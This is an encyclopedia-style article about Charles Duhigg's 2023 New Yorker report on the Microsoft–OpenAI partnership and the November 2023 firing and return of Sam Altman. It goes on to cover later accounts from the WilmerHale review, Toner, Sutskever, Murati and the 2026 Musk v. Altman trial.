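# Charles Duhigg's 2023 New Yorker article on Microsoft, OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

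## The article, the two companies and the five days in November 2023

"The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" is a report by Charles Duhigg, the American journalist who wrote *The Power of Habit*. The New Yorker published it on 1 December 2023. It is about the alliance between Microsoft and OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It also recounts the crisis at OpenAI two weeks earlier, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back.

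Duhigg had spent about six months on an article about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, centred on their technology chiefs, Kevin Scott and Mira Murati. He was finishing it when OpenAI's board fired Altman, according to *An Open(AI) Marriage*, an item in the newsletter NextDraft that recommended the article on the day it came out. The item described the article as not really about the firing, although it opens with it. In the opening lines that NextDraft quotes, "an executive from OpenAI" calls Microsoft to warn that the board will announce Altman's dismissal within twenty minutes, which starts five days that some people at Microsoft came to call the "Turkey-Shoot Clusterf-ck".

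The standfirst, the short summary under the headline, says that the companies "had honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely", and that OpenAI's board then exploded their plans. It credits the two companies with a careful method and blames the board for the damage. Several of the people involved have since spoken, some under oath, about whether the method was as good as "honed" implies and whether the board had better reasons than "exploded" suggests. This account of the article's contents is based on published reports about it.

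### Who was involved

Satya Nadella had run Microsoft since 2014. Scott, his chief technology officer, had led the company's dealings with OpenAI since 2018, and had known Altman since Altman tried to hire him for an earlier startup, Loopt. Altman had co-founded OpenAI and was its chief executive. Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, already led research, product and safety. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was OpenAI's president and chaired its board.

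Four directors voted to fire Altman, and OpenAI (2023) listed them in the statement announcing his departure. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was the only one who worked there. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute.

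Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The board had nine members until 2023, when the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left. Their departures gave the other four directors a majority, when they would previously have needed a fifth vote. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

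These people had such power over a company worth tens of billions of dollars because of how OpenAI had raised its money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, far more than they expected to raise as a charity. In its March post *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control.

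The cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times what they had invested, so a backer who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed documents, with a large purple box at the top, accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

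OpenAI had added legal layers by 2023, but the nonprofit still controlled the company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a board that controlled the nonprofit, which owned a managing company, which in turn controlled the business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in that business but no seat on the board. So when four directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, the largest investor, they were using a power that every investor had accepted in writing. The arrangement's weak point proved to be that staff could leave if they disliked the result.

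OpenAI has since abandoned the caps, and shareholders now own ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new structure, which the company announced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. When the change took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the corporation and the foundation held 26%.

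### Microsoft's thirteen billion dollars

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in three rounds. In July 2019 it put in $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019), which meant OpenAI would run its systems in the data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft also obtained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, dates Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI to March 2021 and puts it at up to $2 billion. Its account draws on more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, has brought against both companies. Neither company made the investment public until January 2023, when they announced the third and largest one.

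OpenAI (2023) described the third round only as "multi-year" and "multi-billion", and added that OpenAI was still a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit. Microsoft would not give a figure either. GeekWire reported that month that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the deal was not financially material to the company's business. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg News that it came to $10 billion over several years. With that figure, the three rounds add up to the "reported thirteen billion dollars" in Duhigg's opening lines. Part of what OpenAI received was computing credit, not cash.

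In return, Microsoft got products built on OpenAI's models, a family of assistants it calls Copilot. The first, GitHub Copilot, suggests code to programmers as they type. Microsoft owns GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. Later versions of Copilot draft and summarise documents on request in Office programs such as Word and Excel.

Scott described how the first Copilot came about in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, which the analyst Ben Thompson published in February 2023. Scott said it began with the realisation that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could turn a plain English description of a task into working code. Turning that ability into a product took a lot of work by teams at OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft, and he acknowledged that it had not all gone smoothly. He thought Copilot was the first major product that could not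 have existed without advanced AI. The companies applied what they had learned to their next joint project, a chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which he called a bigger but smoother undertaking.

Scott justified the partnership by arguing that talented researchers, computing power and data were too scarce to spread thinly over competing projects, so Microsoft had stopped some of its own AI work and sped up other parts. He considered OpenAI the best AI team in the world for its size. Microsoft would build the infrastructure and help sell the results, and other companies would build on the models as they had once written programs for Windows. Scott was speaking on the day of a product launch, with Altman beside him, and his 2018 emails, since released through the lawsuit, are much less enthusiastic. Nadella gave a similar account to Stratechery in May 2024, six months after the crisis.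 He said the unconventional bet had been to commit so much computing power in 2019, when OpenAI believed in it more firmly than anyone else, including some people inside Microsoft.

Altman was franker about the risk. He told Stratechery that he had once imagined OpenAI would train a model and "throw it over the wall" for Microsoft to turn into a product, but in practice each company needed the other at every step. OpenAI wanted computers and data from people using the products. He found this dependence "a little bit scary", and said that "no contract in the world can protect you" from it. The two companies had to rely on trust between a few people, including Altman, whom OpenAI's board removed nine months later.

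The bet now looks somewhat less successful. Kahn (2026) reports in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that by May 2026 fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft's 450 million office suite customers were paying for Copilot, and rival tools had overtaken GitHub Copilot among programmers. The exclusive arrangement with OpenAI had also ended. None of this was visible in late 2023, when Microsoft looked like an early winner of the AI boom and how it had become one was an obvious subject for an article.

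### From the firing to the return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, the four directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to take over. They told Altman at noon Pacific time the next day and published their statement immediately. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Duhigg reported that they had agreed to act quickly and without warning because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

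Microsoft learned of Altman's firing only minutes in advance. According to GeekWire, Murati called Nadella and Scott ten to fifteen minutes before the board spoke to Altman, which fits the article's opening scene.

The board wrote in its statement that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job, reporting to her. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

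Over the weekend Nadella and some of OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had called "exceptionally qualified" two days before, wanted to rehire both men. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

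Nadella responded within hours by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Neither man ever took up the post, so the announcement was closer to a fallback offer, though Fortune (2023) treated it as a completed hiring and noted that people were calling Nadella the winner of the weekend. In his message to staff after the crisis, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for having been ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

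The offer weakened the board's position because OpenAI's employees now had somewhere to go together. In a letter on Monday 20 November, they demanded the directors' resignation and threatened to leave. More than 500 of about 700 had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on it that day, and the count eventually reached 745 of 770. Sutskever also signed, and he apologised publicly for his part in the firing. The employees probably had help with the letter. Fortune's writer understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital backers had helped to draft it. Those backers had a reason to help, since their stakes in OpenAI might have been worth nothing if Altman and Brockman had joined Microsoft.

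The directors relented on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep a seat. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* dates the announcement to Tuesday night, while Fortune (2023) dates it to early Wednesday. Both are right, because it was late evening in San Francisco and past midnight in New York. Some accounts date the return to 22 November for the same reason.

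Neither side got everything it wanted. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into the events that had led to his dismissal. Altman formally resumed his post on Wednesday 29 November, and Murati again became chief technology officer. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that Microsoft would join the board as a non-voting observer. In messages to staff that day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and Taylor promised an independent review under a committee of the board.

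Duhigg's article appeared two days later, before the committee of Taylor and Summers had named the lawyers who would carry out the review. Taylor announced on 8 December that they would come from the firm WilmerHale.

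## What the article's unnamed sources said, and how it was received

When Duhigg's article came out, the board had still given no example of what Altman had failed to be candid about. Duhigg gave one, from unnamed sources. By their account, the episode began with an academic paper that Toner had helped to write and ended with the directors comparing what Altman had told each of them.

### What reporters had already found

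The quarrel over Toner's paper had already been reported when the article appeared. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), published the day before, went through the theories then in circulation. Reuters had suggested that a research advance called Q*, apparently able to do basic mathematics, played a part in the firing, but other sources soon cast doubt on that. The New York Times and others had reported that Altman confronted Toner because he found her paper too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. He then allegedly tried to get her off the board. CJR treated this as part of a wider conflict between people who wanted to develop AI quickly and people who wanted to go slowly, and thought the first group had won.

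A person familiar with the board's thinking had already given a less dramatic explanation in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023). According to this source, the directors had gradually stopped trusting what Altman told them and felt they could not oversee the development of powerful AI without that trust. The source said that no single incident or leap in the technology had led to the firing. An internal memo that leaked the day after the firing also attributed it to a "breakdown in communications" rather than "malfeasance". Many observers assumed these explanations were incomplete.

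An older dispute also concerned the board's membership. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, said the New York Times report was the first "glimmer of an explanation" he had seen. He took from it that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should fill the empty seats. With the board down to six people, removing one could decide who controlled it.

### What Toner's paper argued

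In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable to others who have good reason to doubt them. It proposes "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it does not follow through.

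They described four kinds. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building test facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on how its systems behave. Or it can take on a reducible cost, which it may recover over time, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

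Two of the three case studies in *Decoding Intentions* are about governments, one on military AI and the other on AI that respects democratic values. OpenAI appears in the third, which is about companies that release language models. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, written for policymakers, mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The passage that caused the trouble compared two attempts by companies to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document on the risks of its GPT-4 model. Toner and her co-authors noted that researchers had received it well, but judged it less successful as a signal to everyone else, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. Rivals had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. The paper also listed complaints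 about copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and how easily users got around the safety controls.

Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The paper classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, and described the delay as a sign that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had appeared to spur.

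OpenAI clearly comes off worse in this comparison, though the criticism was milder than some of the coverage implied. The Decoder wrote that the paper accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype. Toner and her co-authors had written nearly the opposite, that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model its customers were already using, and that the frenzy was a side effect. They argued that an action not meant to send a message can draw attention away from a deliberate signal. Still, a sitting OpenAI director had put her name to a publication that held up a competitor as the better example, and a chief executive could object to that without disputing anything the paper said.

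### The attempt to remove her

Altman did object. According to Duhigg's account, as The Decoder relayed it, he confronted Toner and then spoke to other directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors talked among themselves, they found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Duhigg's source said that Altman had tried to play them off against each other. The directors concluded that they could no longer trust him to run a company whose work they considered dangerous if done badly.

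Reports later in December gave more detail about the central allegation. Time magazine, also citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. The New York Times identified McCauley as the director whose view he had allegedly misrepresented.

One false report of this kind could have mattered a great deal because the board had only six members, and removing Toner took four votes. If Brockman sided with Altman, they needed two more votes from Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley. A director who believed that one of the others had already agreed would have thought their own vote would decide the matter.

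The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, argued that Altman wanted Toner removed only to gain control of the board, and that the paper was a pretext. In Gwern's account, her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint a sympathetic replacement and then more allies until nobody was left to check him. The vote count partly supports this, since Altman and Brockman would have needed just one ally on a board of five. But Gwern was inferring motive from that count, and the ally may not have existed. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that Sutskever, the most likely candidate, had been recommending Altman's dismissal to fellow directors since early October, before the paper came out, though Altman may not have known this.

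According to The Decoder's summary of the article, Altman thought he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. He saw the affair as a normal, healthy argument among directors, some of whom lacked experience and felt intimidated by their responsibilities. The Decoder qualified "ham-fisted" with "allegedly", so Altman may not have said it to Duhigg directly.

Despite the word "manipulative," the two versions agree that Altman wanted Toner off the board and went about it badly. This is the firmest part of the story, because his side had no obvious reason to concede it unless it was true. It is harder to establish what he said in the individual conversations, because only Altman and the director he was talking to heard it, and a reader cannot tell whether Duhigg's source was one of those directors or someone who heard about it afterwards. Someone close to the board may reliably report what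 the directors concluded when they compared notes, but not what Altman intended. Someone close to Altman can report what he now says he intended, but has every reason to describe his conduct as clumsy rather than deceitful.

### A secret decision and Microsoft's answer to it

The four directors acted in secret because they feared Altman would fight back. He had won such contests before, including one with Elon Musk over control of OpenAI in 2018. One person who still thought the firing worthwhile after it failed told Duhigg that Altman was now "on notice that people are watching".

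Because the directors acted in secret, they could not test how anyone would react. According to Axios, they expected a campaign from outside the company, but not near-unanimous opposition from the staff. Time reported that senior OpenAI leaders had come to the board with concerns about Altman's behaviour, so directors who had heard those complaints might well have expected support from the same people.

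Microsoft had to improvise a response, which Duhigg described in three parts. It would first support Murati as interim chief executive and try to get the board to reconsider. It would also use its leverage to press for Altman's return. If neither worked, it would hire Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him. Fortune (2023) similarly reported that Nadella immediately started on a plan to reinstate Altman, with the computing power Microsoft supplied as a bargaining chip.

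This account makes the response look more orderly than it must have felt on the Friday afternoon. Duhigg had been reporting on Microsoft's technology chief for months before the crisis, so he was well placed to learn how the company saw it, but he had no such head start with the directors. One of his unnamed sources defended them, saying they needed to hold Altman accountable to make sure that AI benefited humanity. Duhigg himself found it hard to tell whether they were "more terrified of sentient computers or of Altman going rogue".

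### What readers took from the article

Duhigg's article described how Microsoft and OpenAI built products together, and how carefully they did it, but most of the immediate coverage focused on a boardroom dispute in which Microsoft had no part. Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman "was not consistently candid"*, presented the article as explaining what Altman had been less than candid about, which earlier reporting had left open. Business Insider's *We now have more details on what the heck happened at OpenAI* was more measured about the novelty. It noted that the New York Times had already reported the failed attempt to push Toner out, and credited Duhigg with further details. The Decoder also led with that attempt.

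Gary Marcus, an academic and entrepreneur who writes about AI, drew the strongest conclusion. He thought Duhigg's reporting exactly fitted the theory that the board had meant what it said about candour. He preferred this theory, which he called "really dopey", to three others that had been popular online. One was that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest. Another, which Marcus associated with the journalist Kara Swisher, was that an incompetent board had staged a palace coup over a difference of opinion. The third, from the writer Mike Solana, was essentially that Toner was a communist.

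Marcus called the article the first direct insight into the board's thinking since its original statement. That was not quite right, since Axios had quoted a source close to the board ten days earlier, though unlike Duhigg it gave no example. Marcus also doubted that an executive who had done nothing wrong would have agreed to return on terms that included an investigation and the loss of his board seat.

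These terms are weaker evidence than Marcus suggested. Altman needed the directors' votes to return, so he would have had to give something up even if he had been entirely candid. Marcus's other examples concerned Altman's candour towards people outside the board. OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million worth of chips from Rain, a company in which Altman had a stake. Altman had also told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, although he held an indirect interest, which OpenAI described as small, through the startup investor Y Combinator. These examples may be evidence of his habits, but they cannot confirm what he told D'Angelo or McCauley about Toner.

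Zvi Mowshowitz still held to the article's version of events when he looked back on the crisis in *OpenAI #12*. In his view, Altman had lied to directors about one another's statements to force out a director he disliked, which he considered part of a broader pattern of conduct that justified the firing.

### A single quarrel or a pattern

Toner gave her first account a week after the article, in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that Fortune summarised. She would not discuss specific incidents, but said that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Elsewhere she denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. Her statements undercut the idea, favoured by CJR, of a battle over how fast to move, but did not contradict Duhigg's account. She also told the Journal that a company lawyer had warned her that if she did not resign at once and OpenAI collapsed, she would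 be in breach of her legal duties. She called this an intimidation tactic, and replied that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission", since OpenAI existed to benefit humanity and not to protect itself.

Time's sources qualified Duhigg's account by describing the attempt to remove Toner as one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not supervise Altman. They denied that it had prompted the decision to fire him. If they were right, the coverage that presented Toner's paper as the cause of the firing was wrong.

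On 8 December, the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and accused Altman of psychological abuse and of setting employees against each other in ways that caused chaos and delays. Some employees said they feared retaliation. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was 'Psychologically Abusive' Before Ouster* described the complaints as a key factor in the board's decision. They are more serious than a quarrel about a paper, but the Post did not get them from the people who had made them. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes the passage in which the Post identifies its sources as "two people familiar with the board's thinking".

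That phrase, or something close to it, appears in Axios, Time and the Post, and it could refer to the thinking of only four directors. The same two or three people may have spoken to several publications, so the agreement between the reports shows that the board's side told a consistent story but is not independent confirmation. The Journal's report about Sutskever was potentially easier to confirm, because he had reportedly brought some twenty examples of Altman misleading executives, and such examples can leave written records. Tech Brew described a 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on his memos. Toner made more detailed charges only in 2024, when she said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information for years, as Fortune (2024) reported.

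Bloomberg came closest to reporting a concession from Altman on the disputed point. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, the Star's reprint of the Bloomberg story, describes private bargaining between Altman and the board over what each would say in public. According to people familiar with the talks, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while he was lobbying for a colleague's removal. That goes well beyond "ham-fisted", but the sources are anonymous, and people negotiating to get their jobs back sometimes offer to apologise for things they do not believe they did. Marcus recalled a report from the same weekend that the talks had stalled because Altman wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing.

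## The board's reasons in later interviews and sworn testimony

Toner would not discuss specific incidents with The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, but she has since described several in public. She, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati have all testified under oath. OpenAI published its own explanation of the firing before any of them testified.

### The WilmerHale review

In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. They concluded that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the firing, and that the directors' statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. They also found that the decision did not come from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors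 and customers.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for hurrying, giving important stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and giving Altman no chance to answer. It said they had expected his departure to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. OpenAI's board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

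The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" his removal only weakly exonerates him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes even when it is not obliged to. The finding about the directors' statement confirms that they gave their real reasons, but leaves open whether Altman had misled them.

A full report might have settled that, but OpenAI has not released one. In April 2026 an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker reported that new directors had to rely on oral briefings. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Mowshowitz concluded that the review was "mostly fake" and had looked only for possible crimes. OpenAI's summary contradicts him on the second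 point, since it lists management and governance among the matters WilmerHale examined, but outsiders cannot check which account is right.

### Toner's examples

Toner gave her first long interview after the review to a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. She spoke voluntarily and faced no cross-examination. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that one of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said Altman had not told the board beforehand and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

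Her account differed slightly in a later deposition, where she said she first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. In both versions, Altman had not told her. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she had left the board before the firing and had no vote to defend. In Altman's favour, OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and he may not have thought the directors needed to hear about it.

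Toner also said the directors had put up with this for so long because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any one incident. After years of such explanations, all four directors stopped believing him. They were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" by the time he tried to push her off the board, the episode at the centre of Duhigg's account.

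That month Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers publicly rejected their claims about OpenAI. They wrote that both women had given ample evidence to WilmerHale for its review, and that the firm had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

### Sutskever's memos

The next substantial account appeared in March 2025, when the Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati, Toner and Sutskever had begun documenting Altman's actions before the firing. The directors had also been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors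 would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever for about seven hours on 1 October 2025, including about his part in the firing. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* confirms that he sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo about Altman. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

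Some reports give the length as about 70 pages. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributes that figure to the New Yorker investigation and says it covers memos about both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had written a separate memo criticising Brockman, which probably accounts for the difference.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, concentrated on where the allegations came from. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. Murati had also passed on the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to most of the other people named, because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". The memo listed several people the directors could consult, but he did not know whether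 they had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

This is the best argument for Altman in the deposition. It does not refute the memo, because Sutskever also described a complaint of his own, that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

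Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He agreed that the directors had rushed, and blamed their inexperience "in board matters". Altman had also complained of their inexperience in Duhigg's article. Hagey had reported that Sutskever expected the staff to cheer, but Sutskever said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

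Sutskever considered Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed her departure with Altman and, "at least at one point", expressed support for it, which gave Altman some reason to think he had an ally. His support may have been sincere, or he may have been avoiding a quarrel with a man he hoped to dismiss.

### The 2026 investigation and the trial

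Farrow and Marantz investigated for a year and a half, interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal documents, including Sutskever's memos and the notes of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single decisive document, and many of the incidents were small, such as offering two people the same job.

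According to people on a call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this. He disputed or could not remember several other events described in the investigation, which printed his denials. Some colleagues have defended him, including Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote after the deposition became public that the record would show Altman was "no more flawed than anyone".

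The trial in *Musk v. Altman* began in Oakland, California, three weeks later. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the firing as evidence that the nonprofit could not control its chief executive. The jury watched recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley, and heard Sutskever and Altman testify in person.

Toner listed Altman's "honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight, two senior managers' complaints about him, and his "manipulation of board processes". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley gave much the same reasons and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour. She added that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. She also supported Duhigg's main allegation. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Altman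 had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. McCauley knew her own view, which makes her a much better witness than an unnamed source, but she had to rely on the other director for what Altman had said.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. Republic World reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, but this probably conflates two parts of his deposition. He said there that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them, most likely through D'Angelo. Altman testified the next day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he answered "I believe so" when asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy.

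On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims, for which he had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether the directors were right to fire him, so the verdict is not evidence on either question.

### Murati's two roles

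Murati supplied much of the case against Altman and then helped to bring him back. In her recorded testimony, she said he had undermined her, had not always been truthful, and had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she nevertheless wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

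In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain themselves or resign, or else the whole executive team would quit. The directors were reluctant to answer. A full answer would have included screenshots that Murati herself had provided. She was also in contact with Altman. Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange in which he asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

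Murati gave her clearest explanation at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, relayed Bloomberg's report that she had acted once she realised the decision might destroy the company. She said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated without her intervention, and that she had seen her task throughout as providing continuity and getting the team back to work. Toner was less generous in her testimony, saying that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

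Murati's explanation is coherent, since she could believe both that Altman deceived people and that dismissing him overnight would be worse. She told the New Yorker reporters that she stood by what she had shared with the board. But she was partly responsible for the danger she describes, because staff might have reacted differently if she, as interim chief executive, had said publicly what she had told the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the attempt to remove Altman failed because she refused to back them. She has reasons to slant her account in either direction, since she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and has a reputation for steadiness to protect.

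### Three disputes over safety approvals

The most concrete allegations concern Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, a few weeks before the crisis. The companies had established its procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Their staff then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including by attacking the model themselves to find weaknesses. Microsoft also reviewed each finished product. The companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4.

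According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Farrow gave a matching account, in which Toner asked for the documentation and discovered that the most controversial features lacked approval. Toner may be the source for both accounts, so they do not necessarily corroborate each other, but the approvals are a matter of record and Altman's statement can be checked against them. It could have been an honest mistake. Neither account indicates that OpenAI released the two unapproved features.

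The second dispute concerns a test in India, where Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users without the joint board's clearance. McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership at the time. The last claim matters because Altman can only have concealed the test if he knew about it by the time of the meeting. He probably did, since an employee already knew, but that does not prove it.

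Microsoft was not fully open in public either. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". A spokesman later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had.

The third dispute, in 2023, was about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Sutskever's memo had a section on Altman "lying to Mira" about the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on whether a review was needed. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the joint board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati testified Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the review, and that she answered "no" when asked whether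 he was telling the truth. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the joint board.

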